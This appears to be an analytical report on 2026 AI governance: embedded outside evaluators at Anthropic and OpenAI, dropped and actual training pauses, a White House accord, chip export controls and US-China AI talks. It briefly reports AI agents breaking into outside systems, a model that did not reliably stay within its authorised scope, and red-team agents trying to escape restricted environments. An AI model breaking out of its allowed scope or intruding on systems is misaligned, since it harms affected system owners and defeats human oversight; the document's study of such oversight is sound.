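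On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to bringing in outside evaluators and giving them access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this. The two companies' later actions allow an unusually direct comparison of how a company acts on its own promise and how a rival acts on the same promise after copying it.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement 33 days later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require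 narrow redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of a risk report, needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could say, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Each company also chooses its own evaluators.

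OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the assessors well chosen and their investigations valuable, but concluded that the terms did not give them employee-level access. OpenAI had followed the other company's restraint, but only in part. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a later White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

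In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, embedded evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

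Funding for evaluators is another problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should neither own shares in a company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should reduce its need for money from AI companies. Smaller groups may have no other source of funding.

There are also fewer independent overseers than the number of agreements suggests. METR works inside Anthropic, is among OpenAI's assessors, and investigated the July attack. An expert group that has seen several companies can compare them, but it may miss the same problems at each.

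Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly try to verify or refute them. A refuted claim would embarrass a company, but none of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run.

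### Promises to pause, and real pauses

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, a new version removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. This is the clearest case in the record of competition weakening a company's safety commitment, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason.

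Only one company at a time can hold a significant lead, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's new condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would. A promise to pause if rivals also paused would work better in a close race, but only if each company could verify that the others had paused. OpenAI had already added a similar exception to its policy in April 2025. The exception allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

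Five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work anyway. After the July attack, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Each company had just discovered that its own agents had broken into other people's systems, and neither was acting at a rival's request. This shared shock explains the timing of the pauses at least as well as imitation does.

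OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after the incident of 20 September and resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI says it used the pause to let teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and repaired previously unknown weaknesses that they found. Reuters also relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Giving up a release is probably a bigger sacrifice than an 11-day delay, so it is stronger evidence that a company in a race can still restrain itself.

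OpenAI decided for itself when to pause training and when to resume it, and no outside body had to approve the restart. During the September pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. A safety case, as used in aviation or nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI called the documentation requirement an aspiration and resumed training three days later.

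The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race model, in which a company loses too much by stopping. They do not refute it, because the model is about precautions that a company expects would make it lose the race. Pausing for a few weeks after a public scandal may harm a company less than continuing, which could bring lawsuits, investigations and angry customers.

### The White House accord

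On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It calls for four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors the abilities and behaviour of its models during training and use, including whether they might break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
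4. A committee of independent board members reviews the results and sees that the company corrects any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal duty, imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also names no auditors and sets no standard for what they must test. It covers only the companies that signed it, and no Chinese developer did.

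The accord extended to four more companies a commitment that Anthropic and OpenAI had made in September, which suggests that restraint can spread among rivals when a government brings them together. But the accord's version is weaker. Amodei had promised access like an employee's, while under the accord a company need only partner with an auditor or evaluator. A company could satisfy the wording by hiring a firm that sees little and publishes nothing.

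The accord improves on the promises of 2023 in one respect, because the companies have since agreed to dates. At a meeting on 3 December, they said they would hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" for their board committees to have met by then. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. Wang and colleagues had also recommended precise wording and public proof that companies keep their promises, but the accord provides little of either.

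The companies still face penalties under older laws. The FTC opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives. A federal task force is considering whether existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible for harm. Some oversight therefore comes from agencies not designed for AI, under an administration that opposes new regulation. These agencies mostly act after harm has occurred, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

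### Chips and the talks with China

MacAskill and, separately, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed international projects that would punish outsiders by cutting off their supply of chips. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and events in 2026 suggest that such a sanction is hard to keep steady. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

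Several other bodies exposed and partly corrected what one department had allowed, although they did so months after the approvals. *The New York Times* reported that some approved buyers had links to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. A Republican committee chairman then published a Republican administration's licensing records, and members of both parties pressed for stricter controls. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

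The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the risks of AI. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI".

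A channel between the US and China could help if one country's AI agents accidentally got into the other's infrastructure, since the affected country might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

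Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government therefore has a text that it could hold the other to.
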